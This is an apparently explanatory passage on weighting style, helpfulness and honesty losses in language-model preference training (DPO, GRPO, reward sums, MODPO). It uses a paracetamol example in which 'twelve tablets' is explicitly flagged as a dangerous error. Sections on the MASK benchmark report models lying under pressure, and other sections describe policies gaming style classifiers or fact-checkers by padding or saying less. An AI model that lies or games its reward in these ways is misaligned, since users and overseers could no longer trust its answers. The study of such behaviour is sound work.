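# Training a language model for style, helpfulness and honesty at once: weighted losses and their trade-offs

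## Background: how preference training works and what it means to add two losses

In preference training, developers adjust a language model using judgements about which answers are better. It follows pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. A model fresh from pretraining tends to continue a question with more questions or stray web text. After the later stages, it answers the question in a particular manner. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference training as largely about style and preferences that are hard to quantify, though he thinks it is wrong to treat it as only about style.

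Most developers want a model to write well, do what the user asked, and be honest and accurate, and no single score covers all of that. A common approach is to score each quality separately, multiply each score by a weight, and train the model on the sum. This raises the questions of how the weights affect the finished model and whether accuracy or instruction-following gets worse as the writing improves.

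A user might ask how many 500 mg paracetamol tablets a healthy adult can take in a day. A plain answer says no more than eight in 24 hours, with doses at least four hours apart. It is correct but rather curt. A polished answer offers sympathy, explains how the drug works and sets out a tidy timetable, but gives the daily limit as twelve, which is dangerously wrong. How these two answers affect the model depends on the training method and on who labelled them.

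### Losses, gradients and steps

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model is doing at something, and training makes it smaller. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step they assign a probability to every possible next token. If the right token had probability p, the standard loss for that token is −log p. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

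The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that researchers write together as θ. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry records how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A training step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ − η · g

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Steps have to be small because the gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current parameters. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert gives a peak learning rate of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in the fine-tuning that followed. The loss alone determines the direction of the step, so the parameters move wherever the loss falls fastest, even if it is a poor measure of accuracy.

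### Copying example answers

The first stage after pretraining is usually supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes example answers (or another model generates them), and the developer trains the model to reproduce them with the same next-token loss as before, leaving the tokens of the question out of the count:

L_SFT = − Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

In this formula, x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t in the example answer, y_<t is everything before it, and the sum runs over all positions. The policy π is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI reused the recipe, with small changes, for ChatGPT.

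Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in an example. If the polished paracetamol answer gets into the dataset, the loss falls as the model learns the sympathetic opening, the timetable and the wrong word, "twelve", which is one token among perhaps two hundred. Training on this loss only makes the examples more likely, since the loss has no term for an answer that the model should avoid.

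### Learning a score from comparisons

Judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a very good one, so the next stage collects comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y).

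To get from scores to predictions about people, researchers use a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A gap of one point means that the judge picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of three points means 95%. Writing y⁺ for the answer the labeller preferred and y⁻ for the one the labeller rejected, the loss for the reward model is

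L_RM = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

A reward model's predictions depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself. Adding the scores of two reward models is also awkward unless they are first put on a common scale.

The label records only which answer the labeller preferred. If a labeller in a hurry prefers the polished paracetamol answer, the data don't show whether the sympathy or the timetable was the reason, and the reward model can end up favouring everything in that answer, including the "twelve". The labels are also noisy. The contractors who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

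### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Once a reward model exists, the developer no longer needs example answers. The policy generates answers of its own, the reward model scores each one as a whole, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is reinforcement learning. Reward alone makes a bad target, though, because a reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data, and enough optimisation will turn up strange text that scores well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift:

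maximise  E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E means the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers. π_ref is the reference model, a copy of the model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy puts probability on answers that the reference model rarely gives. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

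This objective has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either paracetamol answer, and the reward model scores the polished one one point higher. The best policy then produces the polished answer 2.7 times as often as the plain one at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 0.1. The damage a mistaken reward can do therefore depends heavily on β, so a developer who reports the reward without the penalty has described the training objective incompletely.

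### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both by turning the exact solution round. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the best policy, written π*:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

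Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. It would be very expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the policy in training, π, in the place of π* leaves a loss on the policy itself, the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

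Here x is the prompt, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected answers, π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the fixed reference model, β sets how strongly drift from π_ref is penalized, and σ is the logistic function. The developer averages this loss over all the comparisons in the dataset.

At the start of training the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability towards y⁺ and away from y⁻, relative to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues showed from the gradient that each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a multiplier that is large when the policy has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks towards zero once the order is right by a wide margin. When they left the multiplier out, the model could degenerate.

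DPO does not sample new responses during training, so it takes less compute but learns only from the pairs in the dataset. If the only pair about paracetamol sets a curt, correct answer against a polished, wrong one, no term in the loss directly raises the probability of the answer the developer would like best, which is a polished one that gives the correct figure of eight.

### Comparing a group of answers

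Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced for mathematical problems, goes back to sampling. For each prompt the policy generates a group of G answers, each answer gets a reward, and the method asks only how an answer did against the rest of its group:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A_i is the advantage of answer i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Older methods train an extra network to estimate how well an answer should score, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

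Suppose the policy produces four answers to the paracetamol question, and a checker scores each one 1 if it gives the right limit and 0 otherwise. If one answer is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the three wrong ones get −0.58 each. If three are right, they get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four get the same score, every difference from the mean is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the step. GRPO also limits how much any one update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and it applies a KL penalty as a separate term beside the reward. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64 answers per question with β at 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), a report on a model trained for reasoning, describes using 16 answers and a β of 0.001.

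### Adding the losses up

Any of these methods can supply a loss for one quality. With three qualities the developer has three losses, and the weighted sum is

L = w_style · L_style + w_help · L_help + w_honest · L_honest

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, set out the DPO version. Each objective has its own preferred and rejected answers and so its own DPO loss, the weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the gradient of the total is the same weighted sum of the separate gradients. They also warn that this sum can miss a direction in which every objective would have improved. (Developers can put weights in other places too: on rewards, on the mix of training data, or on the parameters of separately trained models.)

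Training on L means looking for the parameters that give the lowest total. The weights act as exchange rates between the losses. With w_honest at 3 and w_style at 1, a step that takes one point off the honesty loss lowers the total as long as it adds less than three points to the style loss. A step that adds one point to the honesty loss also lowers the total if it takes more than three points off the style loss. The formula sets no limit on how high any one loss can go, so a model with a high honesty loss can still have the lowest total if its style loss is low enough. A developer who thinks honesty should come first has not put that priority into the formula.

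The paracetamol pair shows what this can come to. Suppose the people labelling for style prefer the polished answer, the people labelling for honesty prefer the plain one, and helpfulness stays out of it for the moment. Let m be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss when the polished answer is the preferred one, so that m measures how far the policy has moved towards polish. The sum is then

L = −w_style · log σ(m) − w_honest · log σ(−m)

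and its lowest point is where σ(m) = w_style / (w_style + w_honest). With equal weights m is zero, which means that the relative odds of the two answers stay exactly where the reference model had them. All that labelling has bought nothing. With weights of 1 and 3, σ(m) is 0.25 and the policy leans towards the plain answer. Different weights give different compromises between curt and wrong, and no setting pulls a third, better answer out of that pair.

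Real objectives can also conflict, though rarely so completely. In an early Anthropic study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture largely fixed this, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions. The result applies here only by analogy, because the study tested harmlessness rather than style and used old models. It still suggests that some of the conflict comes from gaps in the training data.

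The InstructGPT objective was already a sum of this kind. It combined the reward, the KL penalty weighted by β, and a third term, weighted by γ, that maintained the model's ability to predict pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added the third term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse on several public benchmarks. It greatly reduced those declines without lowering labellers' preference for the model's answers. The team also set priorities outside the formula. When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, the team prioritised helpfulness in training, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation because the team cared most about those.

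DeepSeek-R1 is a more recent example and closer to style. The developers trained its predecessor, R1-Zero, on two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for following the required format. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read, partly because it mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. For R1, the developers added a third reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language. In their own comparison, this reward made performance slightly worse, but they kept it because people prefer readable text.

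## What counts as style, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and how each is measured in training

DeepSeek-R1's reward for reasoning in one language is easy to define, because a program can count the words in that language. Most of the qualities developers want are harder to define, and two teams that both train for "honesty" may reward quite different behaviour.

### Truthfulness and honesty

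A model is truthful when what it says matches the facts, and honest when what it says matches its beliefs. Measuring honesty therefore requires a way to identify those beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a neutral question, provided that it keeps giving the same answer when researchers repeat the question or ask about related details. The paper leaves open whether language models have beliefs in the human sense.

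Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns one checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false about it. To establish what the model believes, the researchers separately ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or a no. A second language model identifies the value each reply states or implies, and a program compares the values. The benchmark counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, and counts the belief as inaccurate if it contradicts the fact. Some pressure prompts resemble everyday writing tasks. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of prompt, including one in which the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

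A model lies if it gives eight tablets as the daily limit for paracetamol when a user simply asks, but writes "twelve" in a leaflet for a client who wants to sell more tablets. If a model also answers "twelve" to every neutral question, its leaflet is honest but untruthful. The remedies differ because the second model needs better information, which the first already has.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from early 2025 or before. Across 27 of them, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Among the ten models whose lying rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most, on 63%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these rates are out of date, but the results are still good evidence that a truthfulness signal can't replace an honesty signal.

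The benchmark's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, and neither evasive replies nor omissions count as lies. A model that dodged every question would therefore get full marks, which would be a problem if a developer trained on the benchmark. The scoring is also somewhat noisy, since the automatic verdict matched the researchers' hand labels 86.4% of the time on a set of 150 examples.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses "honesty" differently, to mean that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it reports 80% confidence it is right 80% of the time. A model that confidently believes something false can pass the MASK test but fails this one. *Alignment for Honesty* points out that people can decide what counts as harmless, but what counts as known depends on the model, so "I don't know" may be honest from one model and false from another.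 A developer therefore can't assume that honesty labels made for an older model still apply, and even new labels may go out of date as training changes what the model knows.

### Helpfulness, style and the rewriting test

Helpfulness is how well a response serves the request. The part that can be checked is instruction-following, which means doing the task within the limits the user set, such as a hundred words or no jargon. A response can follow every instruction and still not help much, for instance when the user has asked the wrong question.

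Style is whatever can change in an answer while its claims stay the same. A rewrite changes only style if a careful reader would list the same claims from both versions, each asserted just as firmly. For example, the dosing advice "No more than eight in 24 hours, at least four hours apart" can become "Sorry you're feeling rough! You can have up to eight in 24 hours, but leave at least four hours between doses." The second version is warmer and longer but gives the same advice. Replacing "eight" with "twelve" changes a claim, so it fails the test however well the sentence reads.

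A phrase like "I am not sure" usually qualifies a claim, even though it looks like a matter of tone. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) treats an answer as a series of assertions, each with its own decisiveness, which should match the model's confidence in that assertion. In the paper's example, an answer states without hedging that Barack Obama is an American politician, but uses "I think" and "I'm not sure" when it says he was born in 1961. Deleting those hedges would change the answer's content by making the claim about his birth stronger.

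But people also write "I think" out of politeness, and models have learned from people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes a case in which researchers repeatedly asked DeepSeek-V3.1 how to make yourself sneeze, and its answers were consistent and correct. A method that estimates confidence from wording still gave the answer a low score because it contained phrases like "I think". Those hedges were either politeness or a poor report of the model's confidence, and the wording alone doesn't show which. It is safer for developers to treat hedges on factual claims as content and exclude them from the style objective.

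**A confident register.** In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), raters scored how confident an answer sounded on a slider from 0 to 100. They were told to judge by word choice and tone and to ignore whether the answer was correct. People can therefore rate confidence as if it were purely a matter of style, but readers use the same cues to decide how far to trust an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) borrows the linguistic terms "weakeners" for expressions of uncertainty and "strengtheners" for expressions of certainty, and examines whether models' use of them matches their accuracy. Adding "without a doubt" to a claim changes its strength and fails the rewriting test. A style objective that only favours crisp sentences can have a similar effect, because a sentence with no hedge already sounds confident.

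Reassurance before bad news can add a factual claim. "Try not to worry, most of these turn out to be harmless" makes a claim about the illness that may be false for this patient, while "I'm sorry, I know this is hard to hear" makes none. Someone rating kindness could easily give both the same score. Moving the bad news from the first sentence to the last doesn't change the list of claims, but a reader who skims may never reach it. This is a weakness of the test, which assumes a careful reader.

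**Added detail and omission.** Adding detail changes an answer's content, even when the user only asked for a fuller answer, and each added claim could be wrong. Omission is harder to notice. Suppose a model shortens an answer about paracetamol by dropping the warning that many cold remedies also contain it. Every remaining sentence is true and MASK would not count the answer as a lie, but someone taking both could exceed the safe dose. Cutting a phrase like "as you may already know" removes no information the reader needs.

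Sometimes style can't be separated from what an answer claims or how helpful it is. In a contract, replacing "may" with "shall" creates an obligation. An explanation for a ten-year-old has to leave out distinctions that need technical words, so the required style limits which claims the answer can make. When a user asks for a sonnet, style is part of the task, so a reply in prose is unhelpful even if it is well written.

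### What raters scored in HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets score each response on five scales from 0 to 4. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had about 200 raters in the United States score 37,120 responses. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters, at least three for each response, and largely kept the earlier guidelines. The figures below come from the second dataset. Agreement is measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The weighting penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

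| Attribute | What raters judged | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement at first | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the response is overall | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | Whether it is free of errors and covers everything the prompt required | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear, consistent and free of repetition | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
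| Complexity | Where its language falls between a child's and an expert's | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | How long or wordy it is, given what the prompt called for | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.55 |

These attributes don't correspond exactly to the four qualities. Correctness differs from truthfulness because it includes completeness. In one worked example in the guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light, and the response copies the passage's first sentence. It gets 4 for coherence but 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, because it isn't the summary requested. Verbosity mixes style with content, since the guidelines tell raters to give a high score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Complexity is the closest to pure style, but its top score goes to language that an expert could have written.

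Higher scores for complexity and verbosity are also not inherently better or worse than lower ones. The model that Wang and colleagues trained on the first dataset writes to match the scores the developer requests, and they requested 4 for both by default. *ORBIT* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal activations instead of retraining it, steers towards lower verbosity on the same dataset. The ratings don't determine whether a style score should get a positive or a negative weight, so the developer has to choose.

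These raters agreed more about correctness than about any of the three attributes below it in the table, including wordiness. The gap existed before the clean-up, but the clean-up widened it. Wang and colleagues dropped responses whose helpfulness ratings were far apart, which raises measured agreement on helpfulness and anything closely tied to it. In all, they and their contractor excluded about half of the annotations. Coherence is a special case because nearly every response was coherent, so raters had few real differences to agree on. Agreement also doesn't show that the raters were right, since they may share a misconception. The team removed prompts containing code because its raters lacked the expertise to judge them.

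Because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in this dataset, a developer who includes both as separate objectives in a weighted sum counts much the same judgement twice.

### What a judge model scored in UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of human raters. They collected about 256,000 responses from 17 models, four for each prompt. GPT-4 saw all four together and scored each from 1 to 5 on four aspects, with a written reason for each score:

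- Instruction-following covers the goal of the task and any restrictions, including requested styles and formats.
- Truthfulness means that a response fits the prompt and real-world knowledge and doesn't contradict itself.
- Honesty means that a model knows what it does and doesn't know, and expresses uncertainty accordingly.
- Helpfulness means giving useful and correct answers.

The honesty rubric gives 1 to a confident but entirely wrong response, 3 to "I don't know", and 5 to a response that is either confident and correct or precise about what is uncertain. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) used the same template for evaluation, including its rule that a response with no hedges counts as confident. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open set of training recipes, adapted the rubric, which also appears in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language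 Models* (2026).

This rubric doesn't check what the model believes. It compares confidence with correctness, so an honest mistake stated flatly gets the lowest mark, while a true statement that the model believes is false would get the highest. The rubric also rewards guessing. If a flat answer is either fully right, with probability p, or entirely wrong, it scores 1 + 4p on average. This beats the 3 for "I don't know" whenever p is above one half, so a model with a 60% chance of being right scores better on average by sounding certain than by declining to answer.

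Cui and colleagues averaged the scores for the four aspects to get a single reward, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. A response that scores 1 for honesty and 5 for the other three aspects therefore gets the same reward, 4, as a response that scores 4 on all four.

To test how far a judge model could be trusted, Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's overall preferences with those of three people on 400 pairs of responses. GPT-4 agreed with an individual person 59.7% of the time, where chance would give 33% because ties were allowed. The people agreed with one another slightly less often, between 55% and 58% of the time. The choice of judge still changed the results considerably. When judging the same responses to one set of questions, people preferred the team's trained model in 46% of comparisons, while GPT-4 preferred it in 61% and Claude 3 Sonnet in 74%. Both judge models are long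 out of date, so the size of the gap may not carry over, but a developer who swaps judges should expect the reward to shift. Cui and colleagues also warn that judge models can favour certain lengths and styles, a bias that human ratings of helpfulness share.

### Other ways to make a signal

Rewritten examples are the cleanest way to isolate style. The developer rewrites an answer without changing its claims, then uses the new version for supervised fine-tuning or pairs it with the original for DPO. If both versions make the same claims, the pair can't teach the model to prefer a false one. The rewriter, often another language model, is the weak point because it may change the claims. If it drops a caveat to make a sentence flow, training reinforces the omission along with the better rhythm. Rewriting can also be used to train honesty. The developer samples several answers to a question,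 adds "possibly" where they disagree, and trains on the result.

A style classifier is a network that predicts a label, such as "formal", from text. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, had GPT-4o infer which features had probably led someone to prefer one response to another. They separated style (clarity, conciseness, format, vividness or consistency) from tone, informativeness, background knowledge and harmlessness, and allowed one feature in each category. They then trained classifiers to predict from a prompt which features its answer should have. The training labels were GPT-4o's guesses about people's reasons, so the classifiers could learn its errors. When a classifier is used to score responses, the policy can also learn to raise its score without improving the text, for example by adding "furthermore" throughout.

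A formula is cheaper and has no random noise at all. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the US school year at which someone could read a text:

grade = 0.39 · (words per sentence) + 11.8 · (syllables per word) − 15.59

Cutting the average sentence from 20 words to 10 lowers the grade by 3.9, even if the text is no easier to follow. Wang and colleagues used this formula to check how well their first model responded to requests. Asking for more complexity raised the grade only from 8.5 to 9.1, while asking for more verbosity raised the average length from 422 to 1,125 characters.

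Pairwise labels don't record the rater's reasons, so they suit qualities that people recognise but can't define, such as charm. Programmatic checks are useful when a developer can define the quality exactly. A few lines of code can confirm, with the same result every time, that a reply has three bullet points and fewer than a hundred words, but they can't detect whether the bullets repeat one point in different words.

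Fact-checkers measure truthfulness more directly. A typical one splits a response into separate claims, compares each with a reference source and reports the share that the source supports. It makes mistakes when it splits a claim badly or when the source is wrong or incomplete. A model can also raise its score by saying less, since a response with one safe claim scores 100%. Multiple-choice tests avoid this because the model has to spread its probability over a fixed set of answers. Wang and colleagues used one, TruthfulQA, to measure the correctness of their first model. But such a test can't detect a false sentence in a long reply. To keep the model from gaining by saying less, a developer can also reward completeness alongside the fact-checker's score, but must then decide how many extra correct facts make up for one false one.

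## Where the weights can be placed: on losses, rewards, data or model parameters

A developer with a style signal and an honesty signal can apply the weights to the losses, to the rewards within one reinforcement-learning run, to the share of training data from each source, or to the parameters of separately trained models. The same weights, such as 0.9 on style and 0.1 on honesty, can favour the polished but wrong paracetamol answer under one placement and the plain one under another.

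### Weights on the losses

The weighted sum of losses introduced earlier is the most general construction. For any number of objectives it is

L(θ) = Σ_k w_k · L_k(θ)

Each L_k has its own data, and the losses can be of different kinds. *STYLEDGPT* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a sum of three losses to train an early chatbot to reply in the style of Sherlock Holmes novels or scientific papers. The first pulled the model's word probabilities towards those of a second model trained on text in the target style. The second fell when a classifier recognised the style in a sampled reply. Neither loss depended on the message being answered, so on their own they soon led to irrelevant replies. The third was the ordinary next-token loss on real conversations, included to keep replies on topic.

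Developers often add that same next-token loss to preference training. In InstructGPT it took the form of the pretraining term, weighted by γ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which trains models that handle images as well as text, has a similar term but computes it on supervised fine-tuning examples, because the team had no access to the pretraining data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes adding the loss to DPO:

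L = L_DPO + 0.2 · L_NLL(y⁺)

L_NLL(y⁺) is the next-token loss on the preferred answer. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. For example, if the log-probability of the preferred answer drops by 2 and that of the rejected answer drops by 5, the gap widens by 3 and the loss falls. Meta's team added the extra term to prevent this and to preserve the desired formatting. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a small model that grades other models' answers, gives a coefficient of 1 for the same term, chosen after trying 0.5 and 1.

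These terms are close to a fluency objective, since they fall as the model's text becomes more like the examples. They also affect content, because the model copies the preferred answer's mistakes along with its wording. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning models were slightly more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, except for the smallest model with the pretraining term, which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. This exception is weak evidence that the pretraining term reduced truthfulness, because it comes from one small model from 2022.

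### Two labels on the same pair

In the earlier paracetamol example, the style labeller preferred the polished answer and the honesty labeller preferred the plain one. Let m again be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which grows as the policy moves towards the polished answer. With weights of w on style and 1 − w on honesty, the sum of the two losses is lowest at

m = log( w / (1 − w) )

The combined loss is lowest at m = 0 with equal weights, at about m = 2.2 when the style weight w is 0.9, and at about m = 4.6 when w is 0.99. Beyond that point, moving towards polish raises the weighted honesty loss by more than it lowers the weighted style loss. This limit can still allow a very large shift when β is small. With m at 2.2 and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the polished answer by about 3.5 billion.

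If both labellers prefer the polished answer, the two terms merge:

L(m) = −w · log σ(m) − (1 − w) · log σ(m) = −log σ(m)

The weight has disappeared. The loss keeps falling as m grows, so nothing in the formula sets a stopping point. For pairs that carry both labels, the weights therefore matter only where the labels disagree. If a developer's style and honesty labels agree on 95% of such pairs, changing the weights changes the loss on the other 5%. (This treats each pair in isolation. In a real network all the pairs share the same parameters, so training on one pair also shifts the margin on others.)

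### Weights on the data

A developer can also leave the losses alone and change how often each dataset comes up in training. If a share p_k of the examples comes from dataset D_k, the average loss is

L(θ) = Σ_k p_k · (average loss on D_k)

Drawing 90% of the examples from the style data and the rest from the honesty data gives the same gradient, on average, as weighting the style loss 0.9 and the honesty loss 0.1, so the minimum and the limit on disputed pairs are also the same. The two methods can still differ in practice. When honesty examples are scarce, giving them a large loss weight produces occasional large steps, while drawing them more often produces smaller steps but repeats the same examples, which the model may memorise. Joining two datasets also sets the weights, perhaps unintentionally. For example, combining 50,000 style pairs with 5,000 honesty pairs gives weights of about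 0.91 and 0.09.

Bai and colleagues tried both approaches on reward models. They varied the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Separately, they weighted the losses:

L_total = L_helpfulness + λ · L_harmlessness

Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. These figures measure how well reward models predicted people's choices, and do not directly show how a policy trained with those reward models would answer.

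Bai and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be better at distinguishing the two kinds of request and scoring the answers accordingly. This was possible because the helpfulness data came from conversations with people asking for help, and the harmlessness data from separate conversations with people trying to provoke bad behaviour. Style and honesty labels often apply to the same answer to the same question, so a larger model has no such cue, and the limit of log(w/(1 − w)) applies at any size. The small loss in the 52-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence that a large model could combine style and honesty equally well.

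A developer can deliberately supply a cue in the prompt. *AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adds up separate preference losses for helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following, but changes the prompt for each loss to name the quality and the score wanted. The policy can then, in principle, learn a different margin for each prompt. The weights on these losses also change during training, and tend to be larger for qualities on which the model gives its tokens higher probabilities.

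### Weights on the rewards

In reinforcement learning the developer can combine the scores before the policy is updated:

maximise  E[ Σ_k w_k · r_k(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

There is one policy, one KL penalty and one combined reward. From the exact solution given earlier, the best policy has

m = w · Δ_style + (1 − w) · Δ_honest

where Δ is the polished answer's score minus the plain answer's score. The result now depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on which answer scored higher.

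Suppose the polished answer is one point ahead of the plain one on style, so that 73% of style raters would choose it, but three points behind on honesty, so that 95% of honesty raters would choose the plain one. The reward sum uses those gaps directly. With one style label and one honesty label, a sum of DPO losses uses only the direction of each preference. With many labels it also reflects the percentages, and it is lowest where σ(m) equals the weighted average of the two shares of raters who prefer the polished answer. The table compares the resulting values of m, first for this example and then with an honesty gap of ten points. Positive values favour the polished answer, and negative values favour the plain one.

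| Honesty gap | Weight on style | DPO losses added, one label each | DPO losses added, many labels | Rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.0 |
| −3 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.6 |
| −10 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.55 | −4.5 |
| −10 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.65 | −0.1 |

In the last row, adding losses favours the wrong answer and adding rewards slightly favours the right one, although the weights are the same. The results differ because a sum of losses averages probabilities, while a sum of rewards averages scores. When 95% of honesty raters already reject an answer, a worse error can raise that figure to 100% at most, but scores can keep growing with the severity of the error.

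That is useful only if the honesty score tracks how serious an error is. A reward model trained on comparisons mostly learns how consistently people prefer one answer to another, and raters may reject a harmless slip as consistently as a dangerous one. A developer who uses a fact-checker can instead set a larger penalty for a wrong dose than for a wrong date.

Summed rewards also limit m when the objectives agree. If the polished answer is one point ahead on both qualities, m settles at 1, whereas the sum of two DPO losses with one label each would keep pushing m upwards. Reinforcement learning scores newly generated answers, so it can reward one that neither labeller has seen. A polished answer that gives the correct limit of eight tablets would score well on both qualities and beat both original answers. But training can reinforce such an answer only if the policy produces it at least occasionally.

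Adding scores is easier when they share a scale. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained each reward model to predict the raters' scores from 0 to 4, with one output for each of five attributes. They argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality, while a reward model trained on simple comparisons may learn to reward length itself.

The developer still has to combine five numbers into one, and the sign of the verbosity weight matters. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and verbosity a weight of 0.5. Going from the tersest answer to the wordiest then adds two points, enough to offset a fall in correctness from 4 to 2. With a verbosity weight of −0.5, going from the wordiest answer to the tersest adds the same two points, and a model could gain some of them by dropping the warning that cold remedies may also contain paracetamol. A weight of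 zero avoids both incentives, but then the sum doesn't directly discourage padding.

### MODPO: the other objectives inside the DPO margin

Reinforcement learning on summed rewards takes a lot of computing power. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which pursues the same objective with a loss much like DPO's.

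One objective supplies the labelled pairs, and every other objective supplies a reward model trained in advance. Suppose the pairs are about style. The exact solution for summed rewards relates the policy to w · r_style + (1 − w) · r_honest. Solving it for the style reward gives

r_style = (1/w) · [ β log(π/π_ref) − (1 − w) · r_honest ] + constant

As in DPO, the constant cancels in the comparison of two answers. For a pair in which the style labeller preferred the polished answer, the loss is

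L_MODPO = −log σ( (1/w) · [ m − (1 − w) · Δ_honest ] )

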